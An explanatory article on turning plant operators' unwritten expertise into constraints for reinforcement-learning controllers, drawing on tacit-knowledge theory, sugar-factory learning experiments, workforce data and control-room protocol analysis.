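# Turning unwritten operator expertise into constraints for learned control systems

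## What operators know, what learned controllers do, and what a constraint is

Power stations, electricity grids, water works and chemical plants combine automatic control with human supervision. Their operators know many things that aren't in any manual, such as which pump overheats on a long run or what the first autumn storm does to the river intake. Engineers can now train control programs to take over part of this supervision, but these programs start without that knowledge. One remedy is to get the knowledge from operators and write it down as constraints, which are conditions a controller must satisfy whatever its objective. How much this can achieve depends on the kind of knowledge, how a trained controller computes its actions, and what a constraint can express.

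### In the control room

Automatic loops make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments in a plant. A loop measures one quantity, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or pump to reduce the difference. If the setpoint for a tank is 60 °C and the water cools to 58 °C, the loop opens the steam valve a little. Process engineers call this layer regulatory control. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) place a second layer above it, setpoint scheduling, which adjusts the setpoints as market and plant conditions change.

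In many plants a person does the work of that second layer. An operator here means someone who runs an industrial process or network, usually from a control room, by choosing setpoints, watching for trouble and stepping in when it comes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* describes workers who read meters and start and stop generators, and others on the grid side who write the switching orders that route current around a line under repair. They typically need several years of training and experience on site to become fully competent. Water operators learn in much the same way, according to the Bureau's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. A trainee watches an experienced operator, takes on routine tasks, and must eventually be able to run the equipment by hand when a power cut or electrical fault causes a malfunction.

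Many of these plants belong to what governments call critical infrastructure, systems such as electricity grids and drinking water whose failure would endanger the health, safety or economy of a whole population. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, adds dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic control as examples of automation that can harm people or property. These plants usually have separate protection logic that shuts equipment down at a limit the designers documented, while an operator's unwritten knowledge mostly concerns what happens well short of that limit.

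### Knowledge that has not reached paper

Such knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge, a name that comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. He began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, is that anyone can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. Tacit knowledge shows in what a person does, but the person has not put it into words, and perhaps cannot. Polanyi's phrase does not distinguish between "has not" and "cannot", though the difference is crucial for an engineer trying to write down what an operator knows.

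In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. He calls knowledge that has simply gone unsaid relational tacit knowledge. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear something so obvious, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, an operator may never mention that two particular pumps must not start together, because everyone on the shift knows it. Anyone who thinks of the right questions can draw out this kind of knowledge bit by bit.

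Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body and the nervous system. Riding a bicycle is the standard case. By Polanyi's formula, a rider who tilts at angle α stays upright by steering a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by the formula, but a fast enough robot might, so Collins counts the skill as one that people can make explicit in principle. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the formula describes the task and leaves the cyclist's own knowledge as tacit as before. The objection seems right, and it is mostly good news for control engineering, because a constraint has to capture the condition that an operator respects but need not reproduce how the operator recognises it. Someone who hears a bearing going bad may be unable to describe the sound, but a vibration sensor with a well-chosen threshold may still detect the fault.

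Collective tacit knowledge is held in the shared practice of a group, and Collins is much less hopeful about making it explicit. His example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what the people around the baker accept, which varies with the setting. He holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", a phrase he chose so as not to rule out some future science of the social. Knowing how strong a taste of chlorine a town will tolerate, and who has to complain before it matters, plausibly belongs in this category.

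Two of the three kinds of tacit knowledge could in principle be written down, and one, for now, could not. But Collins stresses that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to learn them, so a knowledge engineer (the person who questions or observes the expert and writes the result down for a computer) cannot tell in advance which kind an expert has left unsaid.

Another case fits none of them well. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new design of gas laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Success depended partly on the inductance of a lead at the top of the device. Builders who copied a working laser copied its short lead too, and got a working machine without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that it is odd to speak of tacit knowledge when nobody seems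 to have known anything about the lead. Plants probably have similar habits, such as opening a valve in two stages on every shift for a reason known only to someone who left years ago. An interview will not recover the reason. Worse, an observer cannot tell a habit that protects the equipment from one that protects nothing just by watching.

### Limits, cues, priorities and exceptions

Collins divides unwritten knowledge by why it is unwritten. For writing constraints, it also helps to divide it by content. An imaginary operator at a water works can illustrate four things an operator may know.

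She knows limits. Filter 4 is rated for full flow, but she normally keeps it at or below 80 per cent because above that the water comes out cloudy. She knows cues, which are signs of the plant's current or coming state, such as a colour in the river that means trouble at the intake in three hours. She knows priorities between goals. Pumping at night is cheaper, but before a holiday weekend she will pay the daytime price to keep the reservoir full. She also knows when a rule does not apply. During a large fire, she runs filter 4 above 80 per cent and accepts the cloudiness.

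The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) lists water sources, equipment quirks, seasonal quality problems and consumer concerns as things that differ between systems and take experience to manage. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Ganesh Rao, chief executive of RLCore, which sells learned controllers to water utilities, gave an example of an exceptional case. On the day of a big football game, the operator expects the load to rise, but the software has no information that a game is on.

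Limits, cues, priorities and exceptions are not equally easy to convert into constraints. A limit is nearly a constraint already. A controller can use a cue only if some instrument measures it. Priorities compare goals, so someone has to specify how much of one goal to give up for another. Exceptions are awkward because the list of them has no obvious end.

### How a learned controller works

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Most of the cases of interest use reinforcement learning, in which the *state* is the set of measurements that describe the plant at a given moment. An *action* is a change the controller can make, such as adding coolant or changing a setpoint. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows an action. The *policy* maps states to actions, and training adjusts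 it to make the total reward as high as possible.

Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a reactor whose state has just two parts, temperature and concentration, each low, medium or high. Suppose that both are at medium and the controller chooses "high coolant flow". With 90 per cent probability the temperature drops to low; with 10 per cent, because of some disturbance, it stays where it was. A cost (the reward with its sign reversed) penalises distance from the target state, and can penalise energy use as well. In their notation the state at step t is xₜ, the action is uₜ, the cost of a step is φₜ, and training looks for the policy π that solves

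minimise over π:  E[ Σₜ φₜ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

where E is the average over everything that chance may do. Real plants are larger. A single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, far too many for anyone to go through the states one by one and ask what the policy would do in each.

The problem is what φ leaves out. Suppose an engineer penalizes the controller for electricity use and missed demand, and running filter 4 flat out saves electricity. The sum has no term for cloudy water, so the trained policy will run filter 4 flat out. The operator would never have done this, and she probably wouldn't have thought to mention it, because she avoids that state without deliberating. Learning by trial is also dangerous, because the controller has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them lead to bad states. Specialists call this unsafe exploration. Training on the plant's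 historical records avoids live experiments, but those records contain almost no evidence of how bad the bad states are, because careful operators have kept the plant out of them for years.

### What a constraint adds

A constraint rules out such states or actions directly, however much reward they would bring. Experts have to specify less for constraints than they did for the expert systems of earlier decades, which reasoned from experts' rules and needed a rule for every decision. Constraints only have to exclude some decisions, and the controller learns how to make the rest in training.

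Constraints differ in what they apply to. "The reservoir stays above two metres" is a constraint on states. "The pump runs at no more than 90 per cent of full speed" is a constraint on actions. "A pump that has stopped stays off for ten minutes" is a constraint on sequences, since no single reading or command can violate it. Engineers can often turn a sequence constraint into a simpler one by adding a clock to the state. Once "minutes since the pump stopped" is among the measurements, the rule only has to forbid the action "start" while that number is below ten. For more complicated patterns of order and duration, they can use formal languages called temporal logics.

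Constraints also differ in strictness. A controller may never break a hard constraint. It may break a soft one at a cost, or within a budget. Bloor and colleagues write the two requirements on a controller as

uₜ ∈ U(xₜ)  and  P[ xₜ ∈ Xₜ ] ≥ 1 − δₜ

The first constraint limits the action to the set U that the present state permits. The second requires the state to lie in the acceptable set Xₜ with a probability of at least 1 − δₜ. Setting δₜ to zero makes the second constraint hard. If δₜ is 0.01, a controller that acts every five minutes could breach the constraint about three times a day on average, because it takes 288 steps a day with up to a one per cent chance of a breach at each.

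Much reinforcement learning research uses even looser constraints, which have to hold only on average. If the limit is an average of one hour of overheating per batch, eleven batches with no overheating and a twelfth with twelve hours of it meet the limit. Bloor and colleagues say that such constraints suit the learning algorithms well but are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

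Engineers have to judge which form fits a given piece of operator knowledge, and the operator's wording is a poor guide. Operators say "never" about filter 4 and then make an exception for a fire. If an engineer takes them literally and writes a hard constraint, the controller can't make that exception. But if the engineer makes every rule a soft constraint, the controller may do what no operator would whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. Turning a superstition into a hard constraint is also harmful, because the controller then can't discover that the valve never needed two stages.

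### Why the question arises now

Experienced operators are leaving, and official figures give some idea of the scale. EPA put the median age of American water workers at 48 in 2024 and expected a third of operators to become eligible for retirement within ten years. In August 2026 it still described about a third of the water workforce as nearing retirement age (EPA, 2026). In energy, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 2.4 workers close to retirement for every one under 25 in advanced economies, and expects two of every three new hires between now and 2035 to replace retiring staff.

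The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the number of jobs and the yearly openings:

| US occupation | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers | 43,700 (2025) | −4% | about 3,400 |
| Water and wastewater operators | 132,400 (2024) | −7% | about 10,700 |

It expects all of those openings to come from people who retire or move to other work. They amount to roughly 8 per cent of the jobs each year in both occupations, which is less alarming than talk of a retirement wave suggests. The US Government Accountability Office's *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018) made the same point. It reported a projected replacement rate of 8.2 per cent a year for water operators, against 10.9 per cent for all American workers, and found little evidence either way on whether vacancies had harmed compliance with water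 law. The problem is probably timing rather than headcount. An experienced operator may leave before the successor arrives, a risk EPA also raises, so that the two never share the shifts on which the successor would have picked up the other's knowledge of that particular plant.

Vendors have begun to offer utilities learned controllers and related tools. In June 2026 RLCore announced a product that applies reinforcement learning on top of a plant's existing controls to adjust chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. *From Research to Reality*, published by the Canadian research institute Amii, reports that the company's technology is active in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. (RLCore's founders are Amii fellows.) Operators can override the product at any time. They also set its guardrails, which assumes that they can say where the guardrails should go. The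 software starts from a year or two of plant data, so operators' past choices reach it only indirectly, and according to WaterWorld it does not learn directly from what an operator does when taking over by hand.

Others keep the machine in an advisory role. Emerson (2026), a large maker of control systems, announced AI agents for power and water plants. The agents recommend actions and carry them out only with human approval, and Emerson gave workforce transitions as one reason for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, likewise presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of recommendations for its operators.

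The IEA finds that present uses of AI do little to relieve the shortage of technical workers, most of whose work is manual, so the need to replace retirees probably doesn't fully explain why utilities are buying controllers. But retirements and learned controllers both affect the control room, where the two trends may reinforce each other. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who has spent ten years watching a controller choose the setpoints will also have fewer unwritten limits to pass on.

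## Laboratory experiments: can people who control a process say how they do it?

In a plant, it is hard to tell whether operators can't explain a rule or have never been asked to, because no one has a complete list of the rules to compare with their account. Psychologists avoided this problem by inventing small processes whose rules they knew exactly. They let people learn to control one, then asked them what they had learned. The best-known process is a computer simulation of a sugar factory.

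### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to act as the factory's manager. On each turn the manager picks a workforce, from 100 to 1,200 people, and then sees how much sugar the factory made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. The aim is to reach a target, usually 9,000 tons, and stay there. With both quantities on a scale of 1 to 12, the hidden rule is

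P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

where P(t) is the new output, W(t) the workforce just chosen and P(t−1) the output of the turn before. The program treats any result below 1 as 1 and any result above 12 as 12. Usually it also moves the output one step up or down at random on about two turns in three, so experimenters count 8, 9 and 10 as on target.

Suppose the last output was 5. A workforce of 8 gives 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, which overshoots the target of 9. From 11, a workforce of 10 brings the output to 9, and a workforce of 9 then holds it there, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But a workforce of 9 is a poor choice from most other outputs. The game opens at an output of 6, and without the random steps, a manager who hired 9 every time would see the output keep swinging between 12 and 6. Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the ideal workforce lies exactly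 halfway between the current output and the target. It is striking that the learners could say so little about a skill that can be described in one sentence.

Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments, scoring people on how well they controlled a factory and then on a written questionnaire. Each question described a situation in the factory and asked what the output would be next. Practice improved people's control but not their answers. Detailed verbal instruction raised questionnaire scores but did not change control. Talking aloud while controlling the factory had no effect on either score on its own, but people who also received the instruction controlled the factory better. This result gets less attention than the first two, but it matters here because it means that verbal knowledge could affect control when people had to talk aloud as they worked.

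The two scores also tended to move in opposite directions. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) re-examined the ten correlations that Berry and Broadbent had calculated. (A correlation runs from −1, where one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together.) Nine were negative and the average was −0.31, though only one was statistically significant on its own. Broadbent and his colleagues proposed that people learn either through selective effort, after which they can report what they learned, or by passively picking up which things occur together, after which they can report little. Psychologists call the second mode implicit learning. If the two modes really worked against each other, the prospects for elicitation would be poor, because the best operators would be able to report the least.

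### Explanations that come late

A questionnaire might contain the wrong questions, so experimenters also let people explain in their own words. Dienes and Berry (1997), in their review *Implicit learning*, describe what happened when Berry and Broadbent did this. Many people left the space blank, protesting that they were "unable to put it into words". Others gave the true but unhelpful answer that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

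Stanley, Mathews, Buss and Kotler-Cope (1989) tested whether learners' explanations could help other people control the factory. They stopped learners after every ten turns, asked for complete instructions on how to do the task, and gave those instructions to new people to follow. Learners sometimes improved suddenly, but the instructions they gave at that point were no more helpful than before. Only instructions from about forty turns later helped the new people. The learners used their knowledge well before they could explain it, but they did eventually explain some of it.

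However, followers' performance is an imperfect test of an explanation. Dienes (1990) notes in *Implicit concept formation* that people given a rule by Stanley's team scored only 60 per cent, although the rule would have scored 83 per cent if applied consistently. Some explanations may therefore seem poor because people followed them badly. McGeorge and Burton (1989) removed that problem by replacing the followers with a computer. Where they could, they translated each learner's stated rules into a procedure and simulated the factory under it. After 90 turns, 11 of their 28 learners had stated rules that did at least as well as the learners themselves. The other 17 did better than their rules would have done, so they may have known more than they had said.

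This is the laboratory procedure closest to writing an operator's words into a controller. Unlike a person, a program applies the rule without lapses of attention, but it has no common sense to fill gaps in the rule.

Marescaux (1997) also used the sugar factory in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* He concluded that people have conscious access to what they learn there, whether researchers judge by verbal reports or by an objective test, and that there is little evidence for the strong separation others had claimed. This is compatible with the delay that Stanley's team found, since someone who can't explain a skill on the day it appears may well be able to explain it later.

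### Good controllers see less of the factory

Buchner and colleagues, including Dianne Berry, reinterpreted her 1984 result and offered a simpler reason why the better controllers answered fewer questions. They wrote the factory out as a table, with a row for each of the twelve outputs and a column for each of the twelve workforces. Each of the 144 entries, or transitions, gives the next output for that row and column. A typical question, such as what happens if output is 6 and the next workforce is 9, concerns a single entry.

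A good controller reaches the target quickly and stays close to it, so they see the same few table entries repeatedly, while a bad controller strays further and sees many more. The questionnaire draws on the whole table, so the bad controller has seen more of the answers. This explanation doesn't require an unconscious store of knowledge. Both people may remember what they saw equally well and equally consciously, but the good controller never saw most of what the questions cover.

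To test this, the researchers had 38 students at the University of Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns, with a target of 9. The students then answered twelve unannounced multiple-choice questions. The options included every possible output, and an answer one step away from the right one still counted as correct, so a blind guess had at most a one-in-four chance of success. On average, the students were on target for 7.6 turns in the first block and about nine in the second. They saw about 20 different transitions in each block and answered five of the twelve questions correctly.

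A second experiment, with 81 students and three blocks of 20 turns, varied how much of the table people would see. One group kept the same target throughout. The other had a new target in each block (3, 7 and 10, in varying order). This time there were 24 questions. The correlations in both experiments were as follows, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

| Students | Transitions seen and turns on target | Transitions seen and correct answers | Turns on target and correct answers |
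|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, block 1 | −0.03 | 0.28* | 0.01 |
| First experiment, block 2 | −0.40* | 0.37* | −0.10 |
| – 28 intermediate learners | −0.67* | 0.64* | −0.73* |
| – the other 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.61* |
| Second experiment, same target | −0.47* | 0.33* | −0.21 |
| Second experiment, changing target | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

By the second block of the first experiment, the students who had seen more transitions were worse at control and better at answering, as predicted. But the direct link between control and answers was weak. The researchers had expected this because their explanation applies only to the middle stage of learning. Someone who has learned nothing fails at both tasks, and someone who has worked out the equation succeeds at both. When the researchers used a statistical model to separate out these extreme cases, this link was strong among the remaining 28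 students.

The model sorted students by their control and questionnaire scores, so the correlation of −0.73 between those scores is partly a product of the sorting. The sorting did not use the number of transitions, which makes the correlations of −0.67 and 0.64 better evidence. The answers to individual questions also support the explanation. In the first experiment, students got 56 per cent of questions right when they had met the transition and 39 per cent when they had not.

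The second experiment partly contradicted the prediction. Students with a changing target saw more of the table, an average of 39.5 transitions against 31.1, but answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 against 9.7. The researchers suggest that these students saw too many of the transitions too rarely to remember them, which would mean that varied experience helps people answer questions only if they can remember it.

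These students did relatively well on questions about the smallest and largest workforces, which always take the output to 1 and 12 respectively, whatever came before. They could often apply this rule to situations they had never met, so people must acquire more than memory for individual transitions. Buchner and colleagues also note that their argument explains the negative correlations but doesn't weaken other evidence for implicit learning.

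Five of the 38 students had written that a workforce of about 900 was the way to make 9,000 tons. The researchers also simulated 5,000 managers following rules of this type, with the random steps included. Managers who hired 900 people on every turn were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, and the average student did worse than that in both blocks. Staying on target more often than chance is therefore weak evidence that a person has learned how the process responds. A rule can work fairly well even if it misdescribes the equipment, and questions about transitions would never reveal such a rule.

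### Remembering cases

If most learners don't know the equation, they may instead remember what worked. Broadbent and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people build something like a look-up table that pairs situations with actions that worked in them. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas tested this in 1989 by describing situations to people who had just run the sugar factory and asking how many workers they would hire next. People did better when the situation came from their own earlier turns and the target was the one they had practised with. When shown a situation they had handled correctly before, they gave the same response 57 per cent of the time.

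Dienes and Fahey found much the same with 20 volunteers, who had 80 turns of practice. When asked what workforce they would choose, the volunteers were right for 26 per cent of the output levels they had met in training and 7 per cent of those they had not. Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire may have missed this sort of knowledge because it asked people to predict outputs, while running the factory only requires choosing a workforce. In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) examined the evidence for separate conscious and unconscious learning systems. They argued that a test of conscious knowledge must measure exactly the knowledge that people use in the task, and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated unconscious learning satisfactorily.

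However, the look-up table might itself be unconscious. Dienes and Fahey also asked their volunteers whether they recognised each output level from training, and found that choosing the right workforce did not depend on recognising the level. In a study by Squire and Frambach (1990), patients with amnesia learned to run the sugar factory as well as other people in the first session and fell behind only in the second. Both results suggest that some of the learning does not rely on deliberate recollection.

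Dienes and Berry (1997) argue that the right questions do draw out the knowledge, but that people may not know they have it, since many insist they are guessing. At the time, nobody had directly tested the second claim in control tasks. *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* (Sævland and Norman, 2016) later did so with 66 participants, who ran the factory on their own computers. Before seeing each result, participants rated how confident they were that the output would be on target. Their control improved from 2.9 turns on target out of 19 recorded turns in the first block to more than 4.2 in each of the last three. Random choices would have given 2.4. But participants were no more confident on the turns that succeeded than on those that failed. Spreading the practice over five days instead of one sitting made no difference to control.

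An interviewer therefore has little reason to discard an answer just because the operator claims to be guessing and, at least early in learning, may have equally little reason to accept one just because the operator is confident.

How well people can explain a process also depends on how visible its workings are. *The combination of explicit and implicit learning processes in task control* (Berry and Broadbent, 1987) describes a task in which participants had to keep up sugar output while staying on good terms with the union. Some of the relationships in the task were obvious and others obscure, and participants could answer questions about the obvious ones. In 1988, Berry and Broadbent compared two versions of a task in which people tried to control how friendly a computer character was. In one version the character reacted to the player's latest move, and in the other to the move before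 that. Telling players to search for the rule helped them in the first version and harmed them in the second.

Delays are normal in a plant, where water takes hours to pass through a treatment works and a large vessel warms slowly. It is therefore plausible that operators find their rules about slow effects the hardest to explain. But the delayed version of the task may simply have been more difficult, as Green and Shanks (1993) argued. They had failed to reproduce a related finding, that a distracting second task harms learning of the obvious version more than the delayed one.

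### From twelve states to a plant

A student with an hour's practice is very different from an operator with twenty years in the job, and the differences don't all have the same effect on how well a person can explain what they do.

Several differences between the experiments and real plants suggest that operators can say more than the students could. The sugar factory's equation is arbitrary, and general knowledge of factories wouldn't lead anyone to expect that a high output on one turn lowers the next. A real operator has training, drawings, colleagues and some physics to reason with. Operators also have far more time to learn to explain what they can already do. Dienes reports that Sanderson (1989) found a positive correlation between control and predictive knowledge after extended practice on a simulated transport system, the opposite of Berry and Broadbent's result. Buchner and colleagues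 would expect the same positive correlation in anyone who practised long enough to work out the rule.

Long experience does not cure the sampling problem, though, and may make it worse. The sugar factory has twelve states, and students saw only a small part of its table in an hour. A real plant has far more, and a careful operator keeps it within a narrow band of them. Another thousand quiet shifts add depth to what the operator knows about that band and almost nothing about what lies beyond it. (The same thin coverage affects any attempt to infer constraints from operators' logs.)

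A European research project led from Oxford in the late 1980s and early 1990s used more realistic tasks, including simulations of asphalt mixing and of a patient in intensive care. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the researchers concluded that people can control a system successfully if they know which actions suit which situations, even if they don't know how the system is built. This kind of knowledge transferred less well to new problems than knowledge of the system's structure, and the researchers expected the difference to matter more in systems with more possible states. They said this applied to chemical plants and power stations, among other places.

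*Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) reviews computer models of how people learn such tasks. Models that store cases and reuse the successful ones closely match human behaviour in the sugar factory, and researchers have extended them to a simulated water purification plant whose pumps people control in real time. But these models work only where similar situations recur often and the result of each action is soon clear. Routine adjustments on a plant fit these conditions much better than a fault that happens once in ten years. An operator's account of a rare fault is more likely to rest on reasoning about how the equipment works, or on one vivid memory, and the sugar factory experiments provide little evidence of how accurate either would be.

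Trainee operators learn partly by watching experienced ones, but the laboratory evidence that this helps is mixed. Berry (1991) found that people who had watched someone run the sugar factory were no better at running it afterwards, although watching did help with a task whose workings were obvious. If this carries over to plants, a successor who has only observed may miss exactly the habits the departing operator couldn't explain.

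The sampling argument matters when choosing whom to interview, because a constraint marks the edge of the acceptable region, and to place that edge correctly someone must have seen what happens beyond it. The water operator knows her limit for filter 4 because she, or someone before her, once ran it harder and saw the result. An operator with a spotless record may know the normal range well but know little about its edges. People who have been through start-ups, breakdowns and failed trials are likely to know more about the edges, provided they have met each kind of trouble often enough to remember it.

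On the questionnaires in these experiments, people predicted an output or chose a workforce. They did not have to identify states or moves to avoid, which is the information a constraint needs. The closest evidence comes from Buchner's students with changing targets, who remembered little about the middle of the table but could often say what effect the largest and smallest workforces would have. Limits may be easier to put into words than the behaviour between them, but a handful of questions about a simulated factory is weak evidence for that.

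## Recorded think-aloud sessions: protocol analysis in control rooms

Experimenters mostly tested what people could say about the sugar factory after they had finished running it. People can also talk while they work, and an analyst can record them and study the transcript. Psychologists call the transcript a verbal protocol and the method protocol analysis. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers used it on people who ran bakery ovens, steel furnaces, gas networks and power stations. Much of this work left no other trace, because the operators might touch the controls only a few times an hour and spend the rest of the time watching and thinking.

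### From talk to flow diagram

The analyst asks the operator to say whatever comes to mind during the task, without stopping to explain it. Suppose the operator at the water works says, "Reservoir's at 3.1. Bit low, but that's all right. Demand drops after nine, so I'll leave the pump off." The analyst cuts the transcript into the shortest phrases that make sense and labels each one, in this case as a reading, a judgement of the reading, a forecast or a choice of action.

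Next, the analyst groups neighbouring phrases about the same thing and turns each group into a small flow diagram. In this case, the operator reads the level and, if it is low, checks whether demand is about to fall. If it is, she waits; otherwise she starts a pump. *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems* (Umbers, 1976) describes how the analyst builds up these diagrams by comparing a second group of phrases with the first. If both groups concern the same variables, they are examples of one routine, and the analyst combines them in one diagram. If nothing matches, the analyst starts a new diagram.

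People digress and make false starts, so analysts also count how often each phrase appears in similar groups. They may drop a phrase that occurs only once, or only 5 per cent of the time. This is sensible for a psychologist looking for typical thinking, but risky for an engineer looking for constraints. An operator might mention only once in weeks of recordings that she runs filter 4 harder during a fire, and analysts would discard that exception along with the false starts.

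A diagram will fit the transcript it came from, so the analyst has to test it on other material. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, suggest checking whether the record of another event fits the general pattern, or using the pattern to predict what operators will typically do and comparing that with what they did. A more demanding test is whether someone else can do the job from the diagram. John Beishon, who studied a man baking cakes in continuous ovens, proposed giving his model of the baker to a novice to see whether the novice performed like an experienced baker. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) applied a similar idea to fault-finding. They drew diagnostic rules from what process operators said, then used the rules in training schemes to judge how much of the operators' knowledge they had captured.

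### Which reports to trust

Recording and analysing these sessions is wasted effort if people are wrong about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They reviewed evidence that people sometimes don't notice an influence on them, their response to it, or the causal link between the two. When asked for the cause, people give one that seems plausible. An operator who says they open a valve in two stages "to protect the pipework" may be doing the same.

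Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to. In their model, short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to, and the person can say these aloud as they come up. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate product, 315, while someone adding 3 and 4 remembers 7 and has no intermediate step to report.

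With practice, more and more tasks become like adding 3 and 4, where people get the answer without any steps they can report. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides its intermediate results. Recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second, and people can't report how they do it either. This would explain why someone can hear a bearing going bad but not describe the sound.

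If a thought is already in words, thinking aloud only adds the speaking. If it is a picture or a pattern, putting it into words takes some effort, so some thoughts go unsaid when the task is pressing. The wording of the request also matters. Asking drivers to report every hazard they notice, or asking anyone to explain their actions, makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they do the task. Ericsson and Simon are most suspicious of general questions after the event, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people can answer from their ideas of how one ought to do such tasks. They also treat an unprompted remark as better evidence than a "yes" to a leading question.

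Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people who explained their own motives afterwards identified what had influenced them no better than observers did, but the two sides disagree about how far that finding extends. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete. For elicitation, it is safest to put more trust in an operator's remark that "it's at 3.1 and that's all right" than in the same operator's account of why 3.1 is all right.

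In 1980 only a handful of experiments supported the claim that thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, later combined 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Across nearly 3,500 participants, the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down.

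Although one author was testing his own theory, this is strong evidence that thinking aloud seldom harms or helps performance on the task. It does not show that the reports are complete or even true, because someone can do a job equally well while leaving most of what matters unsaid. Thinking aloud also slows people down, which is harmless in a process that changes over hours but is a good reason not to ask for commentary during a real emergency.

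### Five furnaces and one power limit

The most detailed analysis of an operator's talk from this period is *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), which studied the job of sharing electricity among five furnaces at a steel works. The electricity board limited the works to 50 MW in each half-hour and charged heavily for any excess, but the works made the most steel by using all the power it was allowed. Another operator ran each furnace through a cycle of about five hours. Some stages of the cycle needed a lot of power, some a sixth to a third as much, and some none. The power controller could supply a furnace with 0, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what its stage required. Cutting the supply damaged the quality of the steel only in some stages.

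The difficulty was deciding when not to intervene. Suppose the limit is an average of 50 MW over the half-hour, and the furnaces draw 60 MW for the first fifteen minutes. If one furnace then finishes a stage and the total drops to 40 MW for the remaining fifteen minutes, the average is exactly 50 MW. A controller who took the early draw for an overrun and cut the power after five minutes would have lost steel unnecessarily.

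Experienced operators and university students both ran a computer simulation of this task. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, and measures of their control differed little between the two groups. Matching the actions to the displays also revealed little about how people made their decisions, so the researchers asked them to think aloud.

Bainbridge sorted the phrases into eleven types. Four concerned total power: the present rate, the amount used so far and the time elapsed, a forecast, and a comment on whether action was needed. Two concerned choosing an action and carrying it out. Four concerned individual furnaces: the present stage, a figure for that stage, the next stage, and a figure for the next stage. The last type was general comment. About a dozen routines accounted for most of the phrases, around 80 per cent according to Umbers. Operators used each routine to find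 one piece of information, such as when a furnace would change stage. They often then worked from memory instead of looking it up again.

The routines belonged to two main activities. While power use was within the operator's tolerance, he reviewed the furnaces, noting each one's stage and what it would do next. If the next change would push the total too high, he decided in advance how to respond. When power use went outside his tolerance, he first checked whether an upcoming stage change would correct the error by itself. If none would, he picked a furnace to cut, following rules about which should go first.

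He checked the total between steps rather than continuously, and sometimes missed a significant change until he had finished what he was doing. His forecasts could also go out of date. He might plan a cut for when a certain furnace changed stage, then make it even though another furnace had meanwhile removed the need. Bainbridge points out that protocols may be the only way to explain such actions. An engineer writing constraints from the plant's records alone could take the mistake for a rule.

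Inexperienced people at first reacted to whatever error was on the display, and only slowly learned to take coming events into account. They reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, while experienced operators grouped them by stage. The most sophisticated operators could calculate in kilowatt-hours how a coming change would affect the total. Experience did not guarantee good control, though. Some experienced operators were poor at updating their forecasts, and some people could work out the right action but had trouble committing to it.

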